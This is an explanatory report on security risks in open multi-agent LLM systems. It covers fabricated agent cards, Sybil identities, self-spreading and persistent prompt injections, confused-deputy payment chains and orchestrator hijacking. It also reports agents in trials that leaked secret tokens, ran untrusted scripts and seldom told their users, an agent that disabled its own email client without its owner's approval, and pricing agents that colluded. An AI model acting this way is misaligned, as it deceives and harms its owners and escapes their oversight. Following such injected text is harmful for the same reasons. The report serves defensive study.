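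In capability cloaking, an agent has a genuine, harmless card but does something other than what the card describes. One such agent in the test system invented its answers, inflated every number at least 100-fold and attached a banner labelling the data as fabricated. The system never detected it, so the attack was scored as 100% successful. Scores on harmless tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

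An agent that announces its own fabrications is about as easy to catch as a dishonest agent could be, but the sample code never compared an agent's behaviour with its card. The 100% therefore reflects a missing check, and doesn't show how subtle an attack would have to be to get past one.

The other four attacks start after admission. They jam the system with circular or unfinished tasks, make an agent fetch an internal address, or return a document with a hidden script. All four worked in every trial on the unprotected system. Li and colleagues also tried to repeat the attacks on LangGraph, a framework whose agents don't discover each other. Spoofing and cloaking had no equivalent there. A group without discovery avoids those two attacks, but it also can't find new agents when it needs them.

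### Vetting the text, and vetting the model

A company could have a separate model inspect each card before its own agent reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built such a filter, SECCARD, and tried nine models as the inspector. The inspector has no tools and no memory, so a card that fools it can make it misjudge the card but not do anything else. The researchers defined ten kinds of manipulation for it to find. One is a skill that doesn't fit the agent's stated purpose, such as a weather assistant that can transfer cryptocurrency. Another is a set of skills that each look harmless but together give an agent more power than any one suggests.

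The test used 60 harmless cards from the survey and ten manipulated versions of each. The best inspector, GPT-5.5, caught 97% of the 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On the 310 cards as their owners had published them, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of the cards it flagged were harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the harmless cards, which would make it useless for hiring without human review.

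On a further set of 260 invented hostile cards, the share caught ranged from 26% to 92% depending on the model used as inspector. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught the fewest and GPT-5.5 the most. All of these attacks followed the researchers' own ten categories. An attacker who ran drafts through the filter until one passed would probably do better, but the study leaves such adaptive attacks to future work.

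SECCARD checks only the description on an agent's card and never contacts the agent. Even if its filter were perfect, a hostile agent with an honest-looking card would pass.

Testing the agent itself would help, but it can miss a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that its maker chose. Ko and colleagues imagine an attack in which a useful-looking open model joins a team, then leaks data or sabotages the task when the trigger appears. Suppose the new haulier's model misbehaves only for one particular six-digit order number. If the supplier tests it on 10,000 of the million possible numbers, it has a 1% chance of including the trigger.

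Some platforms scan a model's files for malware when someone loads it. These scans can find a malicious program hidden in a file, but not a backdoor in the model's trained weights, because the backdoor consists only of numbers that make the model respond badly to a particular input. Ko and colleagues add that existing scans also produce false alarms and misses.

### When one newcomer arrives as four

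Some groups try to limit the harm a few bad members can do by requiring members to agree, rather than by relying on accurate judgements of each agent. For example, a marketplace's agents might jointly keep a record of which hauliers delivered late, even though some agents may lie, tell different members different things, or stay silent. Computer scientists call reaching agreement under these conditions Byzantine agreement, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who can't trust one another.

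The classical result is that a group of $n$ members can tolerate $f$ faulty or hostile ones only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

A rough argument shows where the factor of three comes from. Since $f$ members may never answer, the group has to be able to decide after $n - f$ answers. But the members who haven't answered might be honest ones with slow connections, in which case all $f$ hostile members are among those who did answer. That leaves $n - 2f$ honest answers, which must outnumber the $f$ hostile ones, so $n - 2f > f$, which means $n > 3f$.

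Suppose the marketplace has seven honest members and strangers can join. If three hostile newcomers join, there are ten members, and the rule requires $3 \times 3 + 1 = 10$, so the group is safe. If a fourth joins, there are eleven members but the rule requires 13, so the group loses the guarantee even though none of the original seven has changed.

This result, often described as tolerating just under a third of the members, depends as much on who decides what counts as a member as on the agreement method. The four newcomers might be one person with four domain names and four valid Agent Cards. That would be a Sybil attack, in which one adversary joins under many identities. Computer scientist John Douceur argued in 2002 that such attacks remain possible under realistic conditions unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Agents from different organisations have no such authority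 over all of them.

An attacker can also add false members more easily than a group can recruit honest ones. A group needs at least $2f + 1$ honest members to tolerate $f$ hostile ones. A script can create 100 false identities in an afternoon, but to tolerate them the group would need 201 honest members, each a real firm.

A group can tolerate a larger share of hostile members if members sign their messages and every message arrives within a known time. But members can't tell from the signatures that one person holds four keys.

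The bound also assumes that the seven honest members stay honest, but when the members are language models, a hostile message may persuade some of them to pass on a falsehood. They may also all miss the same faults, as the contract reviewers did. Byzantine agreement gets honest members to settle on the same record, but that record may still be false.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how easy it can be to create identities. Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported in February that the site's database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents per owner. The site's admission process failed to limit how many agents one person could register or to confirm that an account belonged to an agent.

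The flaw that attracted most attention was a misconfigured database that let outsiders read and change its contents, including the keys that agents used to log in. This was an ordinary software flaw, and it would have been as serious on a network for people. Moltbook shows how easily one person can gain many identities, but its members had no binding decisions to make together, so the case offers no evidence that anyone used those identities to break an agreement.

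### Authority that passes to new agents

Many systems let an agent create helpers for parts of a task, so a hostile newcomer may not need to bring in more identities from outside. Yang and colleagues note that any guarantee about the hostile fraction also needs a rule for how new agents inherit trust. If each helper counts as a member, one hostile agent with permission to create three helpers becomes four hostile members, enough to defeat the seven.

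Spawning also spreads authority to more agents. The new haulier's agent, for example, may now charge up to £800 to the buyer's account. The carrier's payment system can check that a charge comes with a valid credential and stays under the limit, but it does not check that the money is for moving valves.

Suppose the haulier's agent spawns a helper to look up road closures. The simplest way to build this is to copy everything the parent has, including its instructions, notes and credentials. The helper can then spend the £800, although it needs no money to read a traffic website. If an attacker has planted a hostile instruction on that website, the instruction reaches an agent with access to the money. Nobody at the supplier or the buyer approved the helper, and they may not know that it exists.

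A limit can also fail because the software copies it instead of dividing it. If the parent and the helper each count their spending separately against the same £800 limit, they can spend £1,600 in total without either one exceeding it.

A helper can also inherit a compromise from its parent's notes. If the notes already contain a hostile instruction when the helper starts, restarting it from the same notes won't fix the problem. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in agents that revise their own memory and tools. All 40 attacks they tried on Hermes, an open-source agent of this kind, persisted through its updates. The study concerns how one agent changes over time, so it doesn't measure how often a spawned helper inherits a compromise. It shows that an attack can outlast the session in which it arrived when the software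 carries material forward without effective checks.

Vetting test results go out of date. An agent that the supplier approved on Monday may have different notes and tools by Friday but still have the same name and signed card.

### Leaving, and leaving late

A member must be removed when its work is finished or somebody discovers that it is hostile. Taking it off the list of members is easy, but ending its access takes longer because other firms may still accept credentials they received earlier.

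Suppose the supplier gives the new haulier's agent a credential at 10:00 that lasts two hours. At 10:15 the agent creates a helper and obtains a separate two-hour credential for it. At 10:20 the supplier learns that the haulier doesn't exist and revokes the agent's credential. The carrier's payment system downloads the list of revoked credentials every hour on the hour, so it keeps accepting the agent's charges until 11:00. If the revocation doesn't extend to the helper, the helper can keep spending until 12:15.

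The attacker therefore has 40 minutes with one agent and almost two hours with the other, after the supplier has done its part. Agents can place many orders in that time. Within one company, an administrator could shut down the account at once. Here the supplier has to reach every firm that accepts the credential, and it may not know which firms do.

Signing keys have the same problem. AG2's software can accept both the old and new keys while an owner changes keys, so that legitimate cards don't fail. If the owner is changing keys because a thief has the old one, the overlap also gives the thief more time to use it.

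What an agent wrote can also affect the group after the agent leaves. Yang and colleagues point out that shared notes and summaries can bring an agent's influence back after the original exchange has ended. If the false haulier wrote in the marketplace's record that a rival always delivers late, that entry remains after the haulier is removed. Finding it requires a record of who wrote what, and other agents may already have reworded it in their own summaries.

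There is very little experimental evidence on any of this. Yang and colleagues observe that many evaluations keep a group's membership fixed throughout a run. A2ASecBench tests a single choice from a list of cards, and its cloaked agent is a member throughout. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues inspected cards without using the agents they described. None of these experiments follows a group that loses an honest member and gains a hostile one during a task, or measures how long a revoked agent keeps its power in practice.

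## What can one hostile member do to the others?

Suppose the false haulier's agent has passed every check and joined the valve order. It has no access to the supplier's price list or the buyer's bank account, but it can send messages to agents that have it, and those agents act on what they read. The damage it can cause depends less on its own permissions than on what it can get the other agents to repeat, treat as true or carry out.

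### Instructions that copy themselves

An ordinary prompt injection affects only the agent that reads it, but an injection can spread if it also tells the agent to copy the full injection into its next output. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes such attacks. One agent reads a document containing the injection, obeys it and passes its output, which now includes the injection, to a second agent, which does the same. The injection can also give agents different jobs, so that together they carry out a theft neither could manage alone. For example, an agent that can read a database copies out the records, and an agent that can run code sends them to the attacker.

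*Agent Smith* (2024), by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, applied the idea to images. The researchers simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that accepts pictures as well as text. The agents chatted in pairs, and each kept an album of pictures it had seen. The researchers altered one picture so that agents would tend to choose it from their albums and produce harmful output when they saw it. Placing this picture in a single agent's album infected almost the whole population, because every agent that received it went on to show it to others. If each carrier adds one new carrier per round, the number of carriers grows from one to more than a million in 20 rounds.

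A million copies of one model are about the easiest population to infect, because an image that infects one copy infects them all. Agents from different organisations would probably vary more. Both studies also used models that are now old.

Whether an infection takes off depends on how many fresh agents each carrier contacts, $k$, and on the chance that a contacted agent obeys the text and copies it, $p$. On average, each carrier produces

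$$R = kp$$

new carriers. With $k = 5$ and $p = 0.3$, $R$ is 1.5 and the infection grows. If better training halves $p$ to 0.15, $R$ falls to 0.75. An infection that starts with one agent then reaches about $1/(1 - 0.75) = 4$ agents on average before it dies out, as long as most agents are still uninfected. So a defence that is far from perfect can still prevent large outbreaks. But an attacker can raise $k$ instead. If the carrier writes its text in a shared notebook that 40 agents read, $R$ becomes $40 \times 0.15 = 6$.

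### Why removing the source may not end the attack

Stored text can remain after the agent that wrote it is gone, as the false haulier's entry in the marketplace's record did. It can influence an agent that starts work days later and never had any contact with the attacker.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants, shows how this can happen in practice. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues used it to run six agents in a live laboratory environment. OpenClaw stores an agent's personality, operating instructions and notes about its user in text files, which it adds to the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files. Before OpenClaw compresses a long conversation, it also prompts the agent to save anything important to memory. Every 30 minutes, a "heartbeat" wakes the agent and prompts it to work through a checklist.

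Suppose the false haulier persuades such an agent to add "copy new orders to this address" to its checklist. The agent will then read that line every half hour, even if nobody sends it another message. Removing the haulier from the group doesn't remove the line. The line is also more dangerous in the checklist than in the haulier's message, because it now appears among the owner's instructions.

Cleaning one agent may not be enough either. Suppose both the supplier's agent and the carrier's agent have saved the line. The supplier finds and deletes its copy on Monday. On Tuesday the carrier's agent sends a delivery summary that repeats the advice, and the supplier's agent saves it again. The two firms would have to clean up together, or block each other's messages until both had finished. But the supplier can't inspect the carrier's files, and it may not know the carrier has a problem.

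The evidence that attacks persist inside one agent, as they did in the tests by Lin and colleagues, is stronger than the evidence that they keep spreading through a group. Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread between agents. However, their agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to act on their own, and humans started most of what the agents did. An infection that relies on agents contacting one another unprompted would have had difficulty spreading under those conditions.

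### Misleading a group's decision

A hostile member can also do harm without getting any agent to disobey its owner. Suppose three agents vote on which haulier to hire, and one of them is hostile. Voting limits the hostile agent to one vote, but it can still decide the result by persuading one honest agent to vote the same way.

Anthropic tested how well its models notice a liar. In each episode, a "listener" agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It could not see the world it was making decisions about, so it relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

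Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules, one that averaged every report, including the lies, and one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best achievable result.

An agent that lies at a fixed rate is easier to catch than one that lies strategically. The false haulier could report honestly on 14 small decisions and lie about the fifteenth, when the order is large. It could also lie only about things that no other agent can see, such as the state of its own lorries, so the listener would find no contradiction.

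Groups can also choose badly when nobody lies. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, described earlier, each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups on every model except Mythos 5 did worse than chance at choosing between two options. For a group to choose correctly, the agent with a decisive fact had to realise that it mattered and mention it, and the others had to believe that agent over what looked like a consensus.

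These two experiments call for opposite habits. An agent that doubts any claim without independent support will resist a lying scout, but it will also dismiss a colleague who knows something nobody else does. Suppose a group receives 100 warnings that no second agent can confirm, of which 80 are true and 20 are lies. If the group believes them all, it makes 20 mistakes. If it insists on confirmation, it rejects them all and makes 80. With 80 lies and 20 true warnings, the figures reverse. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on how common liars are, which a group that strangers can join cannot reliably know.

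Anthropic argues that making agents more trusting or more suspicious in general would fix one problem but worsen the other. It did not test this directly by making the same model more suspicious and rerunning both experiments. Mythos 5 did well on both, so a model may be able to learn when to trust and when not to. Anthropic points out that people rely on reputations and courts as well as good judgement. These discourage lying, but agents mostly lack them.

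### Misleading with true statements

Catching lies doesn't stop a hostile member from misleading the group with true statements. Suppose it wants to prevent the group from hiring a rival haulier. It reports that the rival delivered late three times in March, that the rival changed its insurer in April, and that a regulator is investigating haulage companies in the region. All of this is true, but the member leaves out that the rival made 400 deliveries in March, so fewer than 1% were late, and that the investigation doesn't involve the rival.

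*Lying with Truths* (2026) studied attacks of this kind. The attackers' agents publicly posted only true fragments of evidence, but chose and arranged them so that the target would draw a false conclusion. Yang and colleagues cite it as a case where truthful reports leave the group with a false belief.

Neither fact-checking nor comparing the other agents' reports would catch this attack, because every sentence about the rival is accurate and the reports would not contradict any of them. An agent could protect itself only by asking for the missing information, such as the rival's total number of deliveries, from another source that had it. The attack in the paper relied on several agents cooperating, so it isn't evidence that one hostile member would do as well. A single member could still try it if the others depend on that member for most of their information.

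### Borrowing another agent's authority

A hostile member can change what other agents say or believe, but it can do more direct damage if one of them is allowed to spend money, run code or open private files. The hostile member doesn't need those permissions itself if it can get that agent to act for it.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. He described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, which had permission to write in the directory that held the company's billing file. Ordinary users did not have that permission. When a user told the compiler to save some of its output under the billing file's name, the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request and overwrote the bills.

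A chain of agents makes the confusion more likely. In the valve order, suppose the buyer authorises a payment agent to spend up to £800 on transport, and an attacker edits a public delivery-status page to say the valves are on hold until someone pays a £750 release fee to a certain account.

1. The supplier's tracking agent, which can read web pages but can't spend money, reads the notice. It reports: "Order on hold; £750 release fee due."
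2. The supplier's inventory agent has the task of getting the valves delivered by Friday. It sends the buyer's payment agent a request to pay the fee.
3. The payment agent confirms that the request came from the supplier, that it concerns transport and that it is under £800. It sends the money.

| Handoff | Why it looks valid | What the receiving agent can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to tracking agent | The page is at the usual address | Who wrote the notice |
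| Tracking agent to inventory agent | The report comes from the supplier's own agent | That the fee appeared only on a page that outsiders could edit |
| Inventory agent to payment agent | A known partner sent the request, and it is within the limit | That no carrier or employee asked for the payment |

Every check in this chain succeeds because each agent checks only the latest sender. The notice began as a claim by an unknown person, became a report by a colleague, and ended as a request from a business partner. The purpose also changed, since the buyer authorised spending to move valves and the payment agent used that authority to pay a thief. Yang and colleagues make the general point that each exchange can be valid on its own, yet a summary or delegation can drop the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision depends on.

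A hostile member can attack more easily than an outsider because it can send the inventory agent a false report directly, without having to edit a web page.

### Hijacking the orchestrator

In the payment example, the agents already planned to arrange transport, and the attacker only added a false cost. An attacker can go further and influence which agent the orchestrator calls next and what job it gives that agent. Researchers call this control-flow hijacking.

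Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) how an attacker's instructions can pass from one agent to another. They wrote hostile text that looked like an error message with instructions for fixing the error. An agent that only read files or web pages found the text and reported the supposed error. The orchestrator then tried to fix it by sending the instructions to another agent that could run code.

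When the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacks through web pages made the system run malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some other combinations of model and orchestrator ran the code in every trial. The attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful actions. This is strong evidence that testing agents separately can miss the problem. It is weaker evidence of how often the attack would work today, because the models are old and the frameworks are designed for one owner rather than several.

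An orchestrator that checks whether every step serves the user's original goal can still miss an attack. In a follow-up study in 2025, Jha, Triedman and colleagues tested defences of this kind and found attacks that got past them, even when an advanced model did the checking. In the example of the false release fee, paying the fee would serve the goal of getting the valves by Friday if the fee were real. To catch the deception, the checker would need information about where the claim came from, which the agents left out when they passed the claim on.

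### When other agents ask for the secret

A hostile member can also ask another agent for its credentials. If that agent hands them over, the attacker can use them directly and no longer needs to trick anyone.

In an internal hackathon reported in November 2026, the American company AE Studio tested whether agents would do this. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service under explicit instructions not to share a secret token, a string that works like a password. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to get help, an agent first had to post its token and run an installation script from a source it had no reason to trust.

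Across 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. When the researchers also told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without this threat.

The agents seldom told their users what they had done:

| What the agent did | Cases | Told the user without being asked | Admitted it when asked |
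|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the token | 43 | 8 | 43 |
| Ran the script | 117 | 15 | 109 |

These counts must include trials beyond the 181, since 15% and 24% of 181 are about 27 and 43. Asking the agent directly about a leak nearly always worked, but an owner who waited for the agent to report one would usually hear nothing.

The results varied a lot by model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in its 50 trials, which is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are cheaper and have openly available weights, accounted for most of the leaked secrets. The trials can't show that price or open weights caused the leaks, because the models come from different developers who trained them differently, though TechRadar presents the difference as one between cheap and expensive models. According to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security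 Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, an unsigned news summary, the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so these two have no comparable score.

In another test, the researchers left notes that mentioned the forum but did not otherwise tell the agents about it. According to a social-media post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026), the agent opened the forum in 80% of 49 runs and signed up in 59%. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script. That is a smaller share than in the main trials, but it suggests that stored text can lead an agent to a hostile group without an invitation.

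The hackathon is a useful warning, but its exact percentages deserve little weight because it used one task and an artificial secret, and nobody outside the company has repeated it. The comparison with the ordinary forum shows the effect of the hostile group only if the demands were the same in both forums. The trials also don't measure how persuasive one hostile member would be, because the agents faced 24 others who all wanted the same thing. However, one attacker could run all 24 accounts (see the earlier discussion of Sybil attacks).

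### How roles change the damage

The same hostile request can succeed or fail depending on how the group divides its work. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving harmful tasks to a single agent and to teams running on the same model. There were 100 browser tasks, 160 coding tasks and 44 desktop tasks. The attacker was a malicious user rather than a hostile member, but the study still shows which team structures let a harmful request through.

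With GPT-4o as the model, the agents completed this share of the harmful tasks:

| Structure | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Orchestrator with one general worker (three versions) | 3–5% | 14–25% | 2–5% |
| Orchestrator with two to four specialists | 27–38% | 18–26% | 5–9% |

In the browser, an orchestrator with one worker was safer than a single agent, but splitting the work among specialists made the system about three to four times more dangerous. In the version with four specialists, one agent could open pages, one could fill in forms, one could scroll and one could click. An agent that only clicks buttons has little reason to refuse. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated companies, where agents with narrow jobs ignored ethical concerns.

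Narrow jobs can't be the whole explanation, though. The single agent refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks while planning them. The orchestrators with specialists also saw the complete requests, but refused only 40% to 45%. Perhaps deciding which agent should do a task makes a model pay less attention to whether the task should be done at all, but the figures alone can't confirm this.

The orchestrators in the coding teams refused even less often, 14% to 26% of the time with specialists, compared with 84% for the single agent. But the coding specialists then refused another 32% to 39% of the tasks, whereas the browser specialists had refused almost nothing. The coding specialists had broader roles, such as design and review, which may have made the harm easier to recognise.

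The agents' low rate of harm on desktop tasks may reflect incompetence more than caution, since the single agent completed only one of 50 harmless ones and the teams completed none. Hagag and colleagues also ran some of the tests on five other models, including GPT-5.4. Teams were more vulnerable than single agents in most configurations, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task.

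### How connections and memory change it

A group's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Suppose one of seven agents is hostile, and each honest agent that receives its false claim has a 50% chance of believing it and passing it on.

- In a mesh, everyone can message everyone. The hostile agent contacts all six others directly and convinces three of them on average, before any of those three repeat the claim.
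- In a star, all messages go through a central agent. A hostile agent on the edge has to convince the centre first, so it convinces fewer than two agents on average. If the central agent is the hostile one, it can reach all six directly.
- In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. A hostile agent at the start convinces about one other agent on average, and the claim reaches the last agent only about 3% of the time.

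The chain looks safest by this measure, but each member hears from only one source. The listener in Anthropic's experiment could catch a lying scout because it received several overlapping reports. An agent at the end of a chain has no second report to compare, so a false claim that does reach it may be harder to reject. A hostile agent in the middle can also remove a warning before later agents see it.

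Choosing between private and shared memory involves a similar compromise. Hagag and colleagues point out that private memory keeps agents independent but can prevent one agent's safety concern from reaching the others. Shared memory lets every agent see the concern, but a false assumption can spread just as easily. The researchers compared star, chain and mesh layouts, as well as private and shared memory, and found no design that was safest in every case.

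Damage also depends on what misled agents can do. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines and, in some cases, administrator rights. One researcher, who didn't own an agent called Ash, told it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its email account, asked twice for confirmation, and then disabled its own email client, all without its owner's approval.

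A person made these requests, but another agent could have sent the same messages. Ash took the sensible precaution of asking for confirmation, but it asked the person who wanted the damage done instead of its owner.

Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches. They set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They gave the agents more access than OpenClaw's makers recommend and, against the makers' advice, let strangers talk to them. A more careful owner would have left less for an attacker to exploit, but when agents in a group have different owners, each owner also depends on how careful the others have been.

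## When does cooperation between models become collusion, and how readily do they collude?

The attacks described so far involve one agent deceiving or misusing the others, but agents can also do harm by cooperating, with none of them deceived. People connect agents so that they can cooperate, and Ko and colleagues point out that banning all coordination would ban the useful kind too. An owner therefore needs to know how collusion differs from ordinary teamwork.

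Collusion is coordination between agents that harms their owners or third parties, or that breaks a rule requiring them to act independently. Suppose a marketplace asks two agents to assess a new haulier separately, and they agree on their scores beforehand. They have colluded even if the haulier turns out to be honest and nobody is harmed, because the marketplace did not get the independent assessments it asked for.

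Not every harm to a third party should count, since almost every deal disappoints somebody. When the manufacturer buys its 400 valves from one supplier, the other suppliers lose a sale. Their loss doesn't count, because they were entitled to compete for the order but not to win it. If a buyer pays more because two suppliers have secretly stopped competing, its loss does count, because it was entitled to have them compete.

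Agents can collude explicitly, by agreeing in words, or tacitly, by watching and responding to one another's actions. If one supplier's agent raises its price and keeps it there only when a rival follows, the two can settle on a high price without exchanging a message. The law treats these cases differently. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of high prices but avoids the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

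The source of the harmful aim also matters. In attacker-induced collusion, someone gives several agents a harmful goal, such as defrauding customers. In spontaneous collusion, the owners give their agents ordinary goals and the agents collude anyway, so there is no attacker to catch. Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion when it happens in markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes it as algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude.

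### A discount and a coincidence

Suppose the procurement agent and the inventory agent agree on a discount of £3 a valve for orders above 500, which brings the price down from £48 to £45. This is a normal deal, even though they have coordinated on a price and a rival supplier may lose business because of it. Both owners gain, and nobody expects a buyer and a seller to settle a price independently.

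Suppose the agents of two rival suppliers agree that both will charge £45, which is less than buyers paid before, and that neither will go lower. This is collusion even though the price fell, because buyers rely on rivals to set their prices independently, and without the agreement one of them might have offered £42.

In the second case, two rival suppliers rent the same model, and both copies set a price of £52 without looking at each other's prices. Independent competition between different models would have produced a price of £45. Buyers pay £7 more per valve, as they might under a cartel, but the copies haven't coordinated. They are making the same mistake, like the contract reviewers with a shared blind spot.

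A researcher could tell the difference by changing one supplier's price and watching the other's. If the first price drops to £47 and the second stays at £52, the two were never connected. If the second price also drops, the supplier could be colluding or competing honestly, so what the prices do next is more informative. Lee describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) on Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error. The programs responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then returned to the high price. That pattern of punishment and return is the usual sign of tacit collusion.

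A copy might also choose £52 because it expects the other copy to reason the same way and reach the same answer. The copies don't communicate or watch each other, so this isn't tacit collusion as defined here, and changing one price would not reveal it. But it isn't quite a coincidence either, since each copy relies on the other to choose the same price. A buyer who wants to rule it out would have to require its suppliers to use different models.

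### Why rivals might keep a price high

Three sellers offer the same product, which costs them £10 per unit. In each round, 90 buyers each want one unit and will pay at most £16. They all buy from the cheapest seller, or split evenly between the sellers if prices are equal.

If all three charge £16, each sells to 30 buyers and earns £6 on each sale, or £180 a round. A seller that drops its price to £15.99 takes all 90 buyers and earns £539.10. If the other two then cut their prices to £10 for good, nobody earns anything from then on.

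Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller cares about the future. Let $\delta$ be the weight it gives to a pound in the next round compared with a pound now. A pound two rounds away is worth $\delta^2$, and so on. Charging £16 forever is then worth

$$180 + 180\delta + 180\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{180}{1-\delta}.$$

Collusion holds if this is at least as much as the single gain from cheating:

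$$\frac{180}{1-\delta} \ge 540, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

A seller with a weight of 0.9 values continued collusion at £1,800, so it has no reason to cheat. A more impatient seller, with a weight of 0.5, values it at £360 and does better by taking the £540, and one such seller is enough to break the arrangement.

More sellers make collusion harder, because each gets a smaller share but could still take the whole market. With $n$ sellers, the weight has to be at least $1 - 1/n$. Eight sellers earn only £67.50 each per round, so each needs a weight of at least 7/8.

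Slow detection also makes collusion harder to sustain. If the other two sellers take two rounds to notice the lower price, the cheat collects £540 twice, and the required weight rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. Collusion should therefore be easier to maintain among agents that can read each other's prices instantly.

This arithmetic shows that collusion can last, but not that it will start. Three sellers that all charge £10 also have no reason to change, because any one that raises its price sells nothing. Bichler and colleagues stress that the theory identifies which outcomes can survive but doesn't predict which one a particular set of agents will reach. Finding that out requires running the market with those agents.

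### What happens when models set the prices

The best-known early experiment with language models is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. By Lee's account, the researchers had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The agents saw recent results and their own short notes on plans and lessons. They couldn't talk to each other, and nobody mentioned coordination, but they soon charged more than the competitive price. In many of their notes, they expressed concern about price wars.

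Small changes to the prompt's wording altered how high prices went. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that prices still remained above the competitive level, including when demand varied at random or one product was better than the other.

In a pricing game from Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

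The price floors are clear evidence of explicit collusion, but the matching prices are harder to interpret. In the three-seller example, sellers that compete fiercely also end up with matching prices, at about £10. Matching prices would therefore indicate collusion at £16 but competition at £10.01. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report the price at which it happened, the number of games or the models that played them.

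Similar agents don't always cooperate, either. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents, which could communicate, all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

### How much the model matters

Lee tested whether collusion depends on which model sets the prices, and whether it persists when sellers use different models. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. Customers had some preference between the products, so a seller that charged slightly more than its rivals lost only some of its sales. Each unit cost the seller 1.00, the competitive price was about 1.33, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit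 was about 2.05.

Lee measured collusion on a scale where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means the profits of a perfect cartel. When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they reached 79%. The figure was 72% when all four ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% when they ran on DeepSeek.

Four GPT-5 nano sellers made no more profit than competing sellers would have, even though they weren't competing. Their prices never settled and drifted above even what a cartel would charge, so customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits would have found nothing wrong.

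Mixing the models didn't reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets with Gemini sellers were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with the highest price and the others could settle near it. Mixed markets with Claude sellers were less collusive, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In a market-governance experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs from different providers also colluded about as much as matching pairs.

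Gemini raised the price in mixed markets, but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other sellers charged a few cents less than Gemini and took some of its customers. Lee concludes that a rule punishing whichever firm raised the price might miss the firm that profited.

Once a mixed market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts by cutting its own price. In the three-seller example, collusion survives because a seller that cheats expects certain punishment, but Gemini's rivals faced a much smaller risk of it. Lee compares the pattern to price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and the others benefit from it. This explanation fits the results better than a strict threat of retaliation, although customers pay a high price in both cases.

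All four models were the cheapest that their providers offered, and Lee set their reasoning to the minimum. More capable versions might behave differently, so the ranking of the four companies deserves little weight. The spread from 24% to 79% is more informative, because it means that a test of one model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

### When collusion breaks down

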